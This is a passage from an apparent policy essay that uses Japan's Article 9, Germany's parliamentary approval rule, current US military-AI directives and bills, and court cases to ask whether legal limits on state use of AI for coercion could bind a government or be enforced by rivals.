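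After the cabinet dropped the 1 per cent cap on military spending, spending stayed close to that level for about three decades, so the written rule cannot have been the only thing holding it down. Overseas missions also grew slowly. Japan paid about $13 billion towards the 1991 Gulf War but sent no troops to fight. In 2004 it sent some 500 soldiers to Iraq, officially for humanitarian work and reconstruction.

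Shinzo Abe, who returned as prime minister in December 2012, wanted to lift the ban on collective self-defence. In August 2013 he appointed a diplomat to head the Cabinet Legislation Bureau, breaking the custom of promoting its deputy head. A former head whose view of Article 9 was inconvenient moved to the Supreme Court, according to The Japan Times' *For no war Article 9 any reinterpretation will do* (2013). In July 2014 the cabinet reinterpreted Article 9 to allow collective self-defence. The bureau kept no documentary record of its deliberations, according to *Prime Minister Abe Subverts Japan's Public Records Act* (2015).

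Only the first of the three conditions changed much. The *Cabinet Decision on Development of Seamless Security Legislation to Ensure Japan's Survival* (2014) also allows Japan to use force when someone attacks a country with which it has close relations, if the attack threatens Japan's survival and clearly endangers its people's basic rights. The cabinet said it was applying the logic of the 1972 statement to a more dangerous world, although the government had used that logic in 1972 to reach the opposite conclusion.

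Abe's coalition partner, Komeito, a Buddhist-based party, limited how far he could go. The party says it insisted throughout on keeping the framework of the traditional interpretation (Komeito, 2015). Abe then needed legislation before the military could use the new powers. The Diet debated it for more than 200 hours and passed it in September 2015, during street protests on a scale not seen since 1960 and 1970. *Japan's Strategic Trajectory and Collective Self-Defense* (Hughes, 2017) reports that about half the public opposed the laws and that 204 constitutional scholars signed a statement calling them unconstitutional. To win votes from three small parties, the coalition agreed to work on closer Diet oversight of military operations.

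In December 2022 Prime Minister Fumio Kishida's cabinet decided to acquire "counterstrike" missiles that could hit bases in an attacker's territory, and to raise spending on defence and related programmes to 2 per cent of national product by 2027. The missiles required no new reading of Article 9, because the government had argued since 1956 that the constitution allowed such strikes as a last resort. Until then it had chosen not to buy the weapons for them.

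### Where the limits stand in late 2026

Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi wants to amend the constitution itself, which requires two-thirds of both houses and a majority in a national referendum. Her Liberal Democratic Party (LDP) alone won two-thirds of the lower house in February 2026, but the governing coalition has no majority in the upper house. The coalition parties also disagree about the text. According to Japan Today's *Path to amendment uncertain 80 years after promulgation of Japan Constitution* (2026), the LDP would keep Article 9 and add a mention of the Self-Defense Forces, while its partner, the Japan Innovation Party, would delete the ban on war potential. Takaichi hopes to have a proposal in sight by February 2027. Sakaiya (2026) writes in *Rethinking Japan's Constitution for a New Era* that voters broadly support a stronger military but are much less convinced that Article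 9 needs to change.

The limits that can be changed without a constitutional amendment are being loosened faster. Until April 2026, Japan could export finished military equipment to partner countries only for rescue, transport, warning, surveillance and minesweeping. Sputnik's *日本首相：取消武器出口限制将增强日本安全* (2026) reports Takaichi's argument that ending this rule will strengthen allies and help prevent conflict. The government is now considering removing a reference to the non-nuclear principles from its export policy. A government source told the newspaper Asahi Shimbun that the wording dated from the coalition with Komeito and no longer suited the current administration, according to Xinhua's *Japanese gov't eyes removing reference to non-nuclear principles from arms export document* (2026). Komeito's departure from the coalition in October 2025 removed a party that could block such changes, without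 any change to the constitution.

The government may revise the non-nuclear principles next. Takaichi told the Diet in October that Japan still upheld them but that there was "still room for discussion" about their wording in the country's main security documents (Xinhua's *Takaichi may revise wording on Japan's three non-nuclear principles* (2026)). Japanese media report that the government may allow nuclear weapons into the country in emergencies. It plans to finish the documents by the end of December, but most Japanese support the existing bans, according to Коммерсантъ's *Беспринципная политика* (2026).

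### Did the limit fail?

Critics think the constitution failed to limit the military in 2014, when the government made a change by cabinet decision that, in their view, required a constitutional amendment. Martin, in *'Reinterpretation' of Article 9 Endangers Rule of Law in Japan*, accepts that a constitution's meaning can change without an amendment, but argues that this should happen gradually and typically through decisions of the higher courts. Hughes adds that the new conditions for using force are so flexible that they may not limit the government much in practice. For example, Takaichi told the Diet in November 2025 that a Chinese attack on Taiwan could count as a threat to Japan's survival under the law. China demanded that she withdraw the remark, and she refused.

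Liff (2018), in *Japan's Security Policy in the "Abe Era"*, argues that the change was slower and more limited. Japan still may not use force solely to repel an attack on another country, and it must suspend support for foreign troops where fighting breaks out. Many of Abe's reforms continued trends that began before him, and he failed to amend Article 9. Yamamoto, a legal scholar, also rejects the claim that the 2014 decision caused a "crisis of constitutionalism".

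Article 9 limited how Japan could use its military much more than what it could build. The ban on having armed forces was effectively gone by 1954. The ban on fighting for allies lasted another sixty years, even though judges did little to uphold it, and the Self-Defense Forces have still never fought a war. But a popular prime minister was eventually able to remove the second ban with a new appointment, a cabinet decision and an ordinary majority in the Diet.

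Japan's neighbours have generally been less reassured than Liff. In 2014 South Korea said Japan must not exercise the new right in matters affecting the Korean peninsula without South Korean consent. China accused Abe's government of inventing a Chinese threat. In CGTN's *When Japan's promise of peace loses its credibility* (2026), a Chinese commentator argues that some of Japan's policies already go beyond the text of Article 9. Chinese state media have an interest in making Japan look dangerous. South Korea's position is harder to dismiss because South Korea is a democracy and, like Japan, an American ally.

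### Article 9 or the American alliance?

Japan's restraint may have owed as much to American protection as to its constitution. About 50,000 American military personnel are based in Japan, and a country with such a powerful protector has less need to fight for itself. In 1959, Japan's Supreme Court described the American forces as making up for the country's own lack of defensive power.

The alliance can't fully explain Japan's military restraint, though, because Washington often wanted Japan to do more. South Korea also depended on American protection, and it sent more than 300,000 troops to Vietnam over the course of the war, while Japan sent none. The comparison is rough, since Japan's defeat in 1945 had left its voters wary of war and its neighbours wary of Japanese soldiers. Still, Article 9 probably gave Japanese leaders a respectable way to refuse American requests.

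Unlike Japan, a state that leads in advanced AI would probably have no stronger state to protect it while it restrained itself, and no occupying power to write the limit for it.

### Germany's parliamentary vote

Germany has relied more on procedure. In 1994 its Federal Constitutional Court ruled that the government could send armed forces abroad as part of a system such as NATO or the United Nations, but that the Bundestag, the lower house of parliament, must approve each armed deployment, normally in advance. A 2005 statute set out the details.

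German judges have been more willing than Japanese judges to enforce constitutional limits on the military. In 2008, Germany's constitutional court ruled that the government should have sought the Bundestag's approval before German crews flew in NATO surveillance aircraft over Turkey during the 2003 Iraq War. The ruling came too late to affect the mission, but it clarified the rule for the next government. The Bundestag approves nearly every request, so the vote mainly forces the government to explain a mission in public and keep its own coalition behind it.

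A rule like Germany's would need rewriting to cover AI. It applies when the government sends armed forces abroad, and it is less clear whether an AI system's attack on a foreign network from a computer at home would count as a deployment.

### How quickly a reading can change

Japan's neighbours had plenty of warning in Abe's case. About 31 months passed between his appointment of a new head of the bureau and the new laws taking effect, and the appointment, the cabinet decision and the Diet debates were all public. Japan's military power did not change dramatically in that time. If a leading state's advantage in AI doubled every four months, as in the earlier illustration, it would grow more than 200-fold over the same period. A rival could then have no useful response by the time the legal change was complete.

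Even in Japan, governments sometimes loosened limits in secret. During the Cold War, Japan agreed to let American ships carrying nuclear weapons call at its ports under certain conditions (Lu 2026, *Revising the Three Non-Nuclear Principles*). A panel appointed by the foreign ministry confirmed the agreement only in 2010. An exception for an AI system could be even harder to detect, because there may be nothing like a ship to photograph and executive lawyers can keep their interpretations secret, as they can in the United States.

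A law on military AI could partly address this problem by requiring the government to publish any new official interpretation of the law and get the legislature's approval before acting on it. It could also protect the post of the official who interprets the law. In Japan, the appointment of a new head of the bureau was the first clear sign that the old interpretation was in danger, almost a year before the cabinet adopted a new one.

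## What do laws on military and coercive AI forbid today?

Article 9 at least addressed war, which Japan's neighbours feared most. American rules on military AI mostly cover narrower matters, such as how much control people keep over a weapon and what the government may do to people at home. A rival might check whether these rules forbid the covert operation described earlier, in which a president orders an AI system to disable another country's air defences.

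### The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons

The main American policy on autonomous weapons is Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023. It covers weapons that can select and attack targets on their own once activated. The directive allows such weapons if commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, but it does not define "appropriate". American diplomats explained at UN arms talks in 2018 that human judgment need not mean manual control, so a commander could decide when, where and why to use a weapon and let it select the targets.

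Most new autonomous weapons also need approval from senior officials, once before development and again before the military fields them. The deputy defence secretary can waive these reviews when there is an urgent military need, although lawyers must still review the weapon. The Pentagon wrote the directive for itself and can rewrite it without Congress's approval.

The directive mainly protects civilians, friendly troops and others whom a malfunctioning weapon might hit by mistake. It excludes cyber capabilities, so it would not apply to an AI system that broke into a rival's air-defence network. Tan (2026) warns in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* that nobody can agree on what "autonomous weapons", the directive's central term, means.

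### Two presidential memoranda

President Biden's October 2024 national security memorandum encouraged agencies to adopt AI, but an accompanying framework ruled out certain uses. For example, agencies could not use AI to track people solely because they had exercised their constitutional rights, or to remove humans from decisions critical to a president's use of nuclear weapons. The framework also required safeguards for other high-impact systems, but an agency's chief AI officer could waive these safeguards in particular cases. Most of the forbidden uses concerned individual rights, and none concerned threats against another state.

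President Trump replaced the memorandum and its associated guidance on 5 June 2026, about 19 months later. His own memorandum, NSPM-11 (White House, *Artificial Intelligence in the National Security Enterprise*, 2026), orders agencies to adopt AI faster and promises "a decisive and enduring AI advantage against any and all adversaries". A rival could hardly read that as a promise of restraint, even though such an advantage need not mean the ability to impose American will on every rival.

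NSPM-11 bars national security agencies from using AI to censor free speech, embed ideological bias, or carry out unauthorised or unlawful surveillance. These limits mostly protect Americans, and the surveillance limit adds little, since unlawful surveillance was already prohibited. The memorandum also requires AI systems to be controllable and to operate within the law. But it gives nobody a right to enforce these rules in court, and Trump or a successor could replace it as easily as Trump replaced Biden's memorandum.

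The memorandum also weakens the check that AI companies can place on the government. It requires agencies to ensure, through contracts or other means, that no company can disable an AI system the military depends on. Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth had already ordered AI suppliers in January to accept "any lawful use" of their models, as Liang (2026) reports in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. The AI company Anthropic refused to drop contract terms against using its models in fully autonomous weapons or for domestic mass surveillance. The Pentagon retaliated, and the dispute went to court. Even Anthropic's terms, as Liang describes them, would not have ruled out a cyberattack on another country if a human ordered it. If suppliers accept any lawful use, only law and government policy limit how the military uses their models.

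NSPM-11 gave the Pentagon 90 days, or until 3 September 2026, to update Directive 3000.09, which it must then review every year. It is unclear whether the new version has appeared, and the memorandum specifies little about what it should contain beyond respect for the chain of command and consistency with the policy of faster adoption. The 2024 defence act requires the defence secretary to notify congressional committees within 30 days of any change to the directive, but the committees need not tell the public. A classified annex to NSPM-11 was due by the same date, so a rival that obtained the new directive could not be sure it had seen all the rules.

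### What Congress has enacted

Congress sets policy for the military through a defence authorisation act, which it passes nearly every year. The 2025 act states that AI should not compromise the principle that humans must take positive action to carry out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. This is a statement of policy with no penalty for a breach, so the lack of a waiver clause makes little difference.

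The 2026 act requires the Pentagon to set up a steering committee on advanced AI, including artificial general intelligence, to study where the technology is heading and how to govern it. It also requires the Pentagon to inform Congress of waivers of Directive 3000.09. Legislators could then object, which may make waivers politically harder to grant. But the Pentagon could avoid reporting a waiver by loosening the directive until a weapon no longer needed one. The 2024 act would then require it to notify Congress of the change, but neither act gives Congress a veto.

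Congress can repeal or amend any of these provisions in its next defence act.

### The bills for 2027

Several senators proposed stricter rules in June 2026. The Senate Armed Services Committee put some of them into its draft of the 2027 defence act, which it finished on 10 June. The draft largely follows a bill by two Democrats, Chris Coons and Jack Reed, which the committee's Republican majority accepted, according to Liang. The draft also urges the Pentagon to use autonomous weapons and AI as much as it can.

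Two other U.S. senators, Mark Kelly and Adam Schiff, introduced separate bills. The committee borrowed heavily from a version of Kelly's bill, the *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act of 2026* (S. 4682). Schiff's bill is the *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026* (HALO Act).

| Text | Human control of weapons | Nuclear weapons | Surveillance at home |
|---|---|---|---|
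| Senate committee draft | Operators must be able to supervise and stop weapons; existing reviews become law | AI may not make the decision to launch or detonate | Some protection, less specific than in other Democratic bills |
| S. 4682 | Similar duties as far as practicable; a testing official must certify the most autonomous weapons | Nothing | Nothing |
| HALO Act | A designated commander keeps ultimate control; senior officials review most autonomous weapons twice | Humans must stay in the chain of decisions | AI may not track people in the United States without a warrant or other legal authority |

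The House committee's version would require the Pentagon to update its own directive with many of the same issues in mind, but would let it decide most of the details. If that version prevailed, the executive would still write most of its own limits.

S. 4682 has no waiver clause, but its wording gives the Pentagon wide discretion. Weapons must allow human supervision "to the maximum extent practicable" and only "when appropriate given system design", so a drone designed to fight without radio contact might need no supervision during its mission. The certification rule is firmer. The Pentagon could not field a weapon able to choose and attack targets without human supervision until its director of operational testing had certified it, so the director could block a weapon simply by not acting. But the president can dismiss the director, and the Pentagon's budget request for the year would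 cut the testing office's funding by two-thirds.

The HALO Act is stricter. For instance, an unmanned weapon that lost contact with its operators could attack only targets that a human had already selected. The Pentagon would also have to publish changes to its ethical principles for AI 30 days before they took effect. That notice would not cover secret legal opinions.

The HALO Act has no general waiver either, but its provisions on existing weapons conflict. The defence secretary would have to immediately stop using any weapon that failed a review, yet would also have to submit any justification for continuing to use it while engineers fixed it. The Act's exceptions are also broad, because they exempt unarmed platforms and systems "that are not weapon systems" from the bans on surveillance, and most surveillance software is not a weapon. Another clause applies those bans to intelligence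 analysis, so a court would probably read the exceptions narrowly, but executive lawyers might not.

None of these proposals had a clear path into law. The House passed its defence bill on 22 July by 216 votes to 212. Most Democrats opposed it because of the war in Iran, and Senate Democrats had blocked the Senate's version a week earlier for the same reason (Lee, 2026, *House Passes $1.15 Trillion Defense Spending Bill*). The House also arranged to attach a disputed bill on voter identification. In mid-October, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization Act* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) still compared the House-passed bill with the Senate committee's version, which suggests that the full Senate had not passed its own.

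The act had probably not become law by early December. The Senate draft would create a command for robotic and autonomous systems, and the Pentagon is already planning an Autonomous Warfare Command. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that, under a memo of 30 November, the defence secretary would delegate existing powers if Congress did not pass the legislation for the command. Any bill that Congress has not passed when its term ends in early January 2027 will lapse. The limits on military AI may therefore fail because legislators disagree about Iran or voter identification, even if most of them support the limits.

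### Human control of nuclear weapons

The United States has made only one commitment on military AI directly with a rival, and it concerns nuclear weapons. When President Biden met President Xi Jinping in Lima on 16 November 2024, they affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use them. Each government published its own account of the meeting, and neither signed a treaty. Biden left office two months later, and a later president could disown the statement without a vote in Congress or formal notice.

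NSPM-11 then ended the rule on nuclear decisions in Biden's framework, leaving only the Lima statement and the policy declaration in the 2025 act. Neither is a binding ban on AI launch decisions, and a rival looking for one would have to wait for something like the Senate committee's clause. Ending the rule does not mean that the United States plans to let machines launch nuclear weapons.

Even that ban would address only part of the danger. It would protect people everywhere from a nuclear war started by a faulty machine, but it would not forbid a president from deliberately ordering a first strike. A nuclear-armed rival may worry more that AI will help the United States find and destroy all of the rival's submarines and mobile missiles. Senator Kirsten Gillibrand introduced a bill on 2 June to ban the use of AI in nuclear targeting, which would have come closer to addressing this fear.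 Liang reports that the committee left that ban out. The targeting ban would not have stopped the United States from attacking the same missiles with conventional weapons or malware.

### European laws that leave out defence

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 bans several uses of AI and regulates many others, but Article 2 excludes systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. The exclusion applies whether a government or a private company runs the system. The Act does cover any civilian use of a military system. One reason for the exclusion is that the EU's treaties leave national security to the member states, so the exclusion does not show that European governments want to use AI against their neighbours.

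The Council of Europe's convention on AI, which opened for signature in September 2024, has similar gaps. It protects human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and countries outside Europe can join. It does not cover national defence. Governments also need not apply it when protecting their national security interests, although they must still respect international law and their own democratic institutions.

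Neither text covers the use of AI against another state's military, so no one would have to waive either before such an operation. A government could comply fully with both and still build AI to coerce its neighbours.

### Would any of these rules stop an attack on a rival?

The covert operation against a rival's air defences would pass nearly every test in these rules. If the president ordered it personally, it would involve human judgment at the highest level. S. 4682 defines the use of force as kinetic, so malware that switched off a radar would not count as force. Directive 3000.09 and the HALO Act both exempt cyber capabilities from their main requirements. The operation would not involve launching a nuclear weapon or spying on anyone in the United States.

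An AI-guided missile attack would be harder to reconcile with the HALO Act. One clause forbids the Pentagon to use AI in any way that violates a US treaty obligation. One such treaty, the UN Charter, forbids states to threaten or use force against one another except in self-defence or with the Security Council's approval. Read literally, the clause would make an unprovoked attack a breach of an American statute, though a president would probably claim self-defence. The Senate committee draft and S. 4682 also require weapons to operate in line with international law, but as a rule about how the Pentagon designs and uses its systems. The HALO Act is still only a bill, and its cyber exemption would remove this protection in the area where a secret attack is easiest.

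Laws on weapons rarely specify whom a country may attack. A ban on chemical weapons does not forbid war, and nobody considers it a failure for that reason. Other laws, including the UN Charter and the US Constitution's provisions on declaring war, deal with when a state may fight, but they address armed force more clearly than coercion by software. A state with a large lead in AI might threaten to shut down another country's banks or power stations without sending soldiers.

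The existing limits could still help a rival indirectly. A rule that keeps people involved in using weapons raises the chance of blocking a breach, because those people might refuse an illegal order or leak it. That benefit shrinks if "appropriate" human judgment comes to mean one commander releasing thousands of drones. Limits on domestic surveillance could also help by making it harder for a government to use AI to identify journalists' sources. Officials who knew about a forbidden operation could then expose it more safely.

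A promise of AI restraint would need more direct language. A statute could, for example, forbid the government to use AI to disable another state's nuclear forces, air defences or power grid except in response to an armed attack. The ban could cover cyber operations and intelligence agencies as well as weapons. Legislators would probably resist such a ban, since even the HALO Act, the strictest of the three Senate texts on human control, leaves the military free to use autonomous cyber capabilities.

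## Can a foreign state enforce another country's AI law?

Suppose Congress passes the ban suggested above, including its exception for responding to an armed attack. A foreign government later finds malware in its radar network and concludes that the United States has broken its own law. It asks a US federal court to declare the attack illegal and forbid another.

The court would not turn the government away merely for being unfriendly. In 1964 the Supreme Court let a Cuban state bank sue in an American court even though Cuba and the United States had broken off relations. Only governments that are at war with the United States, or that it does not recognise, lose this access. But an attack on air defences could easily start a war, and the victim would then be unable to sue.

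### Getting into court

To sue over a violation of a statute, the victim needs a cause of action, meaning a legal right to bring that kind of claim, and a statute that forbids something does not automatically provide one. Paraguay lacked one when it tried to save Angel Breard, a Paraguayan whom Virginia had sentenced to death for murder. The Vienna Convention on Consular Relations requires authorities to tell arrested foreigners that they may contact their consulate, and Virginia had not told Breard. In *Breard v. Greene* (1998), the U.S. Supreme Court found that the treaty did not clearly give a foreign country the right to sue in American courts to overturn a conviction. Paraguay could not use the main civil rights statute either, because it was not a "person" under that law.

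The International Court of Justice (ICJ), the UN court that hears disputes between states, had asked the United States to prevent the execution until the court could rule. The secretary of state wrote to Virginia's governor asking for a delay, but the Supreme Court held that the choice was the governor's, and Virginia executed Breard that night.

The foreign government would also need standing, which requires an injury traceable to the defendant. Failed radars are clearly an injury, but a government that only suspected an attack was coming would have more trouble showing one. In *Clapper v. Amnesty International* (2013), the Supreme Court held that lawyers and journalists who feared the government was intercepting their calls lacked standing, because they could not show that interception was "certainly impending". A rival that asked a judge to stop a secret AI attack before it happened would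 probably fail for the same reason.

Sovereign immunity is the next obstacle, because nobody can sue the United States without its consent, which normally comes from a statute. Germany faced this obstacle in 1999. Arizona had sentenced two German brothers, Karl and Walter LaGrand, to death without telling them of their right to contact their consulate, and it executed Karl on 24 February. Germany went to the International Court of Justice on 2 March, and the next day the court ordered the United States to do everything it could to keep Walter alive while the case continued. Germany then asked the US Supreme Court to enforce the order.

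In *Federal Republic of Germany v. United States* (1999), the US Supreme Court refused to delay Walter LaGrand's execution. The justices wrote that the United States did not appear to have waived its immunity, and they criticised Germany for filing within two hours of the execution. Germany explained that Arizona had admitted only eight days earlier that it knew LaGrand was German when he was arrested. Two justices would have delayed the execution to consider the case properly. Arizona executed LaGrand that day. More than two years later, in its *LaGrand Case (Germany v. United States of America)* (2001), the ICJ ruled that the United States had violated the convention and that its order had been legally binding.

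The Administrative Procedure Act, a general law on challenging federal agencies, might let a foreign government overcome both federal immunity and the lack of a cause of action, because it allows some suits that do not seek money. But the Supreme Court has held that the president is not an agency under the act, and the act exempts military authority exercised in the field in time of war.

### Getting a judge to decide

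Even with permission to sue, the foreign government could run into the political question doctrine, which ended the lawsuit over the ABM Treaty. In 1998 American missiles destroyed a factory in Sudan that President Clinton linked to Osama bin Laden and chemical weapons. Its owners said it made medicine, including more than half of the pharmaceuticals used in Sudan. In *El-Shifa Pharmaceutical Industries Company v. United States of America* (2010), all nine judges of the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, agreed to dismiss the owners' suit. The majority held that judges cannot decide whether an attack on a foreign target was "mistaken and not justified".

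The majority, however, still allowed courts to decide whether the executive has "failed to obey the prohibition of a statute or treaty". The foreign government would argue that its case was of this kind, because Congress had already decided that such attacks were wrong.

The same court read this opening narrowly in *Ahmed Salem bin Ali Jaber v. United States of America* (2017). A 2012 drone strike in Yemen had killed a policeman and an imam who preached against al-Qaeda. Their relatives sued under two statutes, but the court dismissed the case because ruling on it would have meant judging whether military necessity justified the strike. The relatives also cited rules on drone strikes that the executive had published. The court replied that judges do not gain the power to enforce rules when presidents announce them for themselves. This suggests that foreigners could not sue over a breach of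 a Pentagon directive on AI. Loeb (2017), in *The DC Circuit Refuses to Adjudicate TVPA Claim*, accepted that the ruling followed the circuit's precedents but argued that the court should have decided the statutory claim.

An AI statute's exception for self-defence could therefore defeat the suit. In an earlier case about terrorist designations, the D.C. Circuit was willing to check whether an organisation was foreign and had engaged in terrorism, but not whether it threatened national security. A judge might similarly decide whether American malware had disabled the radars, but refuse to decide whether the rival was about to attack.

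Judges may find a ban with the exception too political to apply. Congress could omit the exception, but the ban might then be unconstitutional. Brett Kavanaugh, a Supreme Court justice since 2018, argued in *El-Shifa* when he was a D.C. Circuit judge that courts should not use the political question doctrine to avoid statutory claims. But he added that a law regulating a president's short-term bombing of foreign targets in self-defence "might well" violate the president's powers as commander in chief.

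The government could also invoke the state secrets privilege, which lets it withhold evidence whose disclosure would endanger national security. The leading case is *United States v. Reynolds* (1953), in which the widows of three civilians killed in a military plane crash asked for the accident report. The Supreme Court, without reading the report, let the Air Force withhold it. The report, which became public decades later, described poor maintenance and contained little that looked secret. The privilege can apply even to information that is already public. In *United States v. Zubaydah* (2022), the Court let the government stop two former CIA contractors from confirming that the agency had run a prison in Poland, although a European court had already found that it had.

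The foreign government would then have to prove the attack with its own evidence. It could give the court an analysis of the malware, but this might reveal its methods of detecting intrusions to the Pentagon. An AI system that wrote new code for each target might also leave fewer clues linking the attack to earlier American operations.

Congress could remove some of these obstacles when it wrote the statute.

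| Obstacle | What Congress could do |
|---|---|
| No cause of action | Give foreign governments an express right to sue |
| Standing | Very little, because the Constitution requires an actual or imminent injury |
| Sovereign immunity | Waive it in clear words |
| Political question | Define a breach by facts a judge can check, such as which systems the attack disabled |
| State secrets | Provide for closed hearings with security-cleared lawyers, though a president might claim a constitutional right to withhold the evidence |
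| Proof | Require agencies to keep records of AI operations and let an independent official inspect them |

Legislators would have little political reason to do this for a rival. After the Sudan strike, one House member introduced a bill to compensate people for injuries and property damage, but it died in committee.

### Treaties in American courts

A treaty might give a foreign government a better chance in U.S. courts, but only if it is self-executing, meaning that it needs no further statute to take effect there. Judges will not apply other treaties directly, even though the Constitution makes treaties part of the supreme law of the land.

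In 2004 the International Court of Justice (ICJ) ruled, in a case brought by Mexico, that the United States had violated the consular rights of 51 Mexicans and had to review their convictions and sentences. President George W. Bush told state courts to comply, but Texas refused. In *Medellin v. Texas* (2008), the Supreme Court sided with Texas. Under the UN Charter, each member "undertakes to comply" with ICJ decisions. The Supreme Court read this as a promise of future political action rather than an instruction to judges, and held that the president could not turn that promise into domestic law without Congress. Texas executed José Medellín that August.

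In that case, the president wanted to comply but could not make a U.S. state comply. A treaty on AI restraint would mostly bind the federal government, so a willing president could obey it. If the president were unwilling, the foreign government could enforce the treaty in court only if a statute put it into effect or the treaty clearly required judges to apply it.

Even then, Congress could override the treaty at home. If a statute and a self-executing treaty conflict, American courts follow whichever came later. The consular convention had bound the United States since 1969, but a 1996 statute limited hearings for prisoners who had not developed the facts of their claims in state court, and the Supreme Court applied that limit to Breard. A later defence act could likewise authorise an AI attack that a treaty forbade, and American courts would follow the act, though the United States would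 still owe other countries what it had promised.

### Bases and fighter parts in European courts

The family of the men killed in Yemen also sued in Germany, because the American air base at Ramstein helps relay data to drones. In 2019 a court in Münster ordered the German government to take steps to ensure that the United States complied with international law when using the base for drone attacks in Yemen, according to GPIL's *Federal Administrative Court rules that the United States may continue to use* (2021). A higher court overturned the order.

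In July 2025 Germany's Federal Constitutional Court ruled that the government did not have to act against U.S. drone missions run via Ramstein (Reuters' *Germany's top court dismisses complaint against U.S. drone missions via Ramstein* (2025)). The court accepted that Germany can have a duty to protect foreigners abroad. Newsday reported that this duty requires a "sufficient connection" to German state authority and a serious danger of "systematic violation" of international law. If an American AI attack ran through a data centre or base in Germany, a victim might be able to show the connection, but a single covert attack would be hard to call systematic.

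The court was less receptive in a later case about arms exports. It held that a man in Gaza whose wife and daughter had died in Israeli attacks had no standing to challenge German licences for tank parts. Two lawyers from an organisation that had supported him object in Völkerrechtsblog's *Discretion Without Limits* (2026) that the court treated the existence of export rules as evidence that the rules protected people.

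British and Dutch courts have considered exports of parts for the F-35 fighter jet, which Israel uses. Britain suspended about 30 arms export licences for Israel in September 2024 but exempted F-35 parts that went into a shared international supply. Al-Haq, a Palestinian human rights group, challenged the exemption. The High Court dismissed the challenge in June 2025, holding that ministers, who answer to Parliament and voters, should decide whether Britain withdraws from the supply arrangement.

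Three organisations in the Netherlands got further when, in February 2024, an appeals court in The Hague gave the Dutch government seven days to stop exporting F-35 parts to Israel. In October 2025 the Dutch Supreme Court ruled that the appeals court should have left assessing the risk to the government. It gave the government six weeks to reconsider the licence and kept the ban in place meanwhile. By then the order had blocked direct exports for more than 19 months, although Dutch parts could still reach Israel through other countries.

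The Dutch judges had a public licence to review, and domestic organisations could sue. A secret AI attack would probably involve no licence or public decision that anyone could challenge. The independent licensing body suggested earlier would at least give judges a decision to review. But all these European cases concerned a government's support for another country's military, and judges might be more reluctant to interfere with their own country's armed forces.

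### When a promise binds internationally

A domestic statute does not normally create a duty to other states. A government can create such a duty by putting the same limit in a treaty, or sometimes by announcing it publicly. In 1973 Australia and New Zealand sued France at the International Court of Justice over its atmospheric nuclear tests in the South Pacific. French leaders then said publicly that the 1974 atmospheric tests would be the last. In the *Nuclear Tests* cases (1974), the court ruled that these statements bound France because it had made them publicly and intended to be bound, even though nobody had promised anything in return.

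The International Court of Justice held France only to the wording of its promise. When France announced new underground nuclear tests in 1995, New Zealand asked the court to reopen the earlier case. The court refused because that case had concerned tests in the atmosphere.

The International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, set out principles in 2006 for declarations by which a state binds itself. Heads of state, heads of government and foreign ministers can make them orally or in writing, but the terms must be clear and specific, and any doubt counts against a binding duty. The state may not withdraw a declaration arbitrarily. Whether a withdrawal is arbitrary depends partly on how far other states have relied on the declaration and whether circumstances have fundamentally changed.

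A president who promised at the United Nations never to use AI to disable another state's nuclear forces might therefore bind the United States internationally, even though a speech has almost no legal force at home. A pledge to use AI "responsibly" would be too vague to bind it. Courts are also cautious about treating a speech as binding when the two states could have signed an agreement instead. The ICJ gave that reason in 1986 when it declined to hold Mali to its president's remark about a border dispute. A rapid advance in AI might also give a later president grounds to argue that circumstances had changed.

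### Nicaragua wins and Washington refuses to pay

Nicaragua tried to hold a powerful state to such a duty. In the early 1980s the United States armed the Contra rebels fighting Nicaragua's government and secretly had mines laid in the country's harbours. On 6 April 1984, three days before Nicaragua sued at the ICJ, the United States announced that it would no longer accept the court's authority over disputes with Central American states, although its 1946 declaration had promised six months' notice. The ICJ held it to that promise and took the case. The United States then refused to take further part, and in October 1985 announced that it was ending its general acceptance of the court's jurisdiction.

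In June 1986 the ICJ ruled that the United States had unlawfully used force and intervened in Nicaragua's affairs, and that it owed compensation. The UN Charter lets a winning state ask the Security Council to enforce a judgment, but the United States vetoed resolutions calling on it to comply. Congress approved another $100 million for the Contra rebels that year. Americans living in Nicaragua sued at home to stop the funding, and in 1988 the D.C. Circuit ruled against them, partly because Congress's decision to fund the rebels overrode the earlier UN Charter in American law. Nicaragua dropped its claim for compensation in 1991, after a government friendlier to Washington took office.

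A rival would now find it harder even to get a hearing, because the United States has withdrawn the general acceptance of the ICJ's authority that Nicaragua relied on. The rival would need a treaty that gave the court authority over the dispute, and the United States can leave such treaties too. After losing a case that Mexico brought over consular rights, it withdrew from the protocol that had allowed the suit, according to the Congressional Research Service. An AI treaty could preserve the court's authority over disputes about conduct before a withdrawal, but the United States could still veto enforcement in the Security Council.

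### Lobbying and retaliation

Foreign governments can also put pressure on American politicians directly. In 1995 the Clinton administration did not want to let Taiwan's president visit Cornell University. Taiwan had hired lobbyists in Washington, and after Congress voted almost unanimously for the visit, the administration gave him a visa. But Taiwan had many supporters in Congress, and a rival that had been attacked would have few. The rival's paid lobbyists would also have to register as foreign agents.

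Foreigners can also support people who are better placed to sue or object. Mexico and the European Union both filed briefs supporting the prisoner in *Medellín*, though he lost. Even a judgment that American courts will not enforce may influence an official. After Mexico won at the ICJ in 2004, Oklahoma's governor spared Osbaldo Torres, one of the prisoners covered by the judgment, from execution.

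Retaliation has sometimes worked much faster than litigation. President Bush put tariffs on imported steel in 2002, and the World Trade Organization ruled against them in November 2003. The European Union prepared $2.2 billion of tariffs in response, some of them on goods from politically important states, including citrus fruit from Florida. Bush lifted the steel tariffs within a month of the ruling.

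A state attacked with AI would have less freedom to use military force in response. International law allows force in self-defence only against an armed attack, and the ICJ held in Nicaragua's case that only the gravest uses of force count as one. Malware that switched off a radar for an hour might not qualify. The state could still restrict trade. If it supplied minerals that American chipmakers needed, it might get a quick response, but it would have that leverage only until the chipmakers found another supplier.

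## Would courts stop a president who broke the limits?

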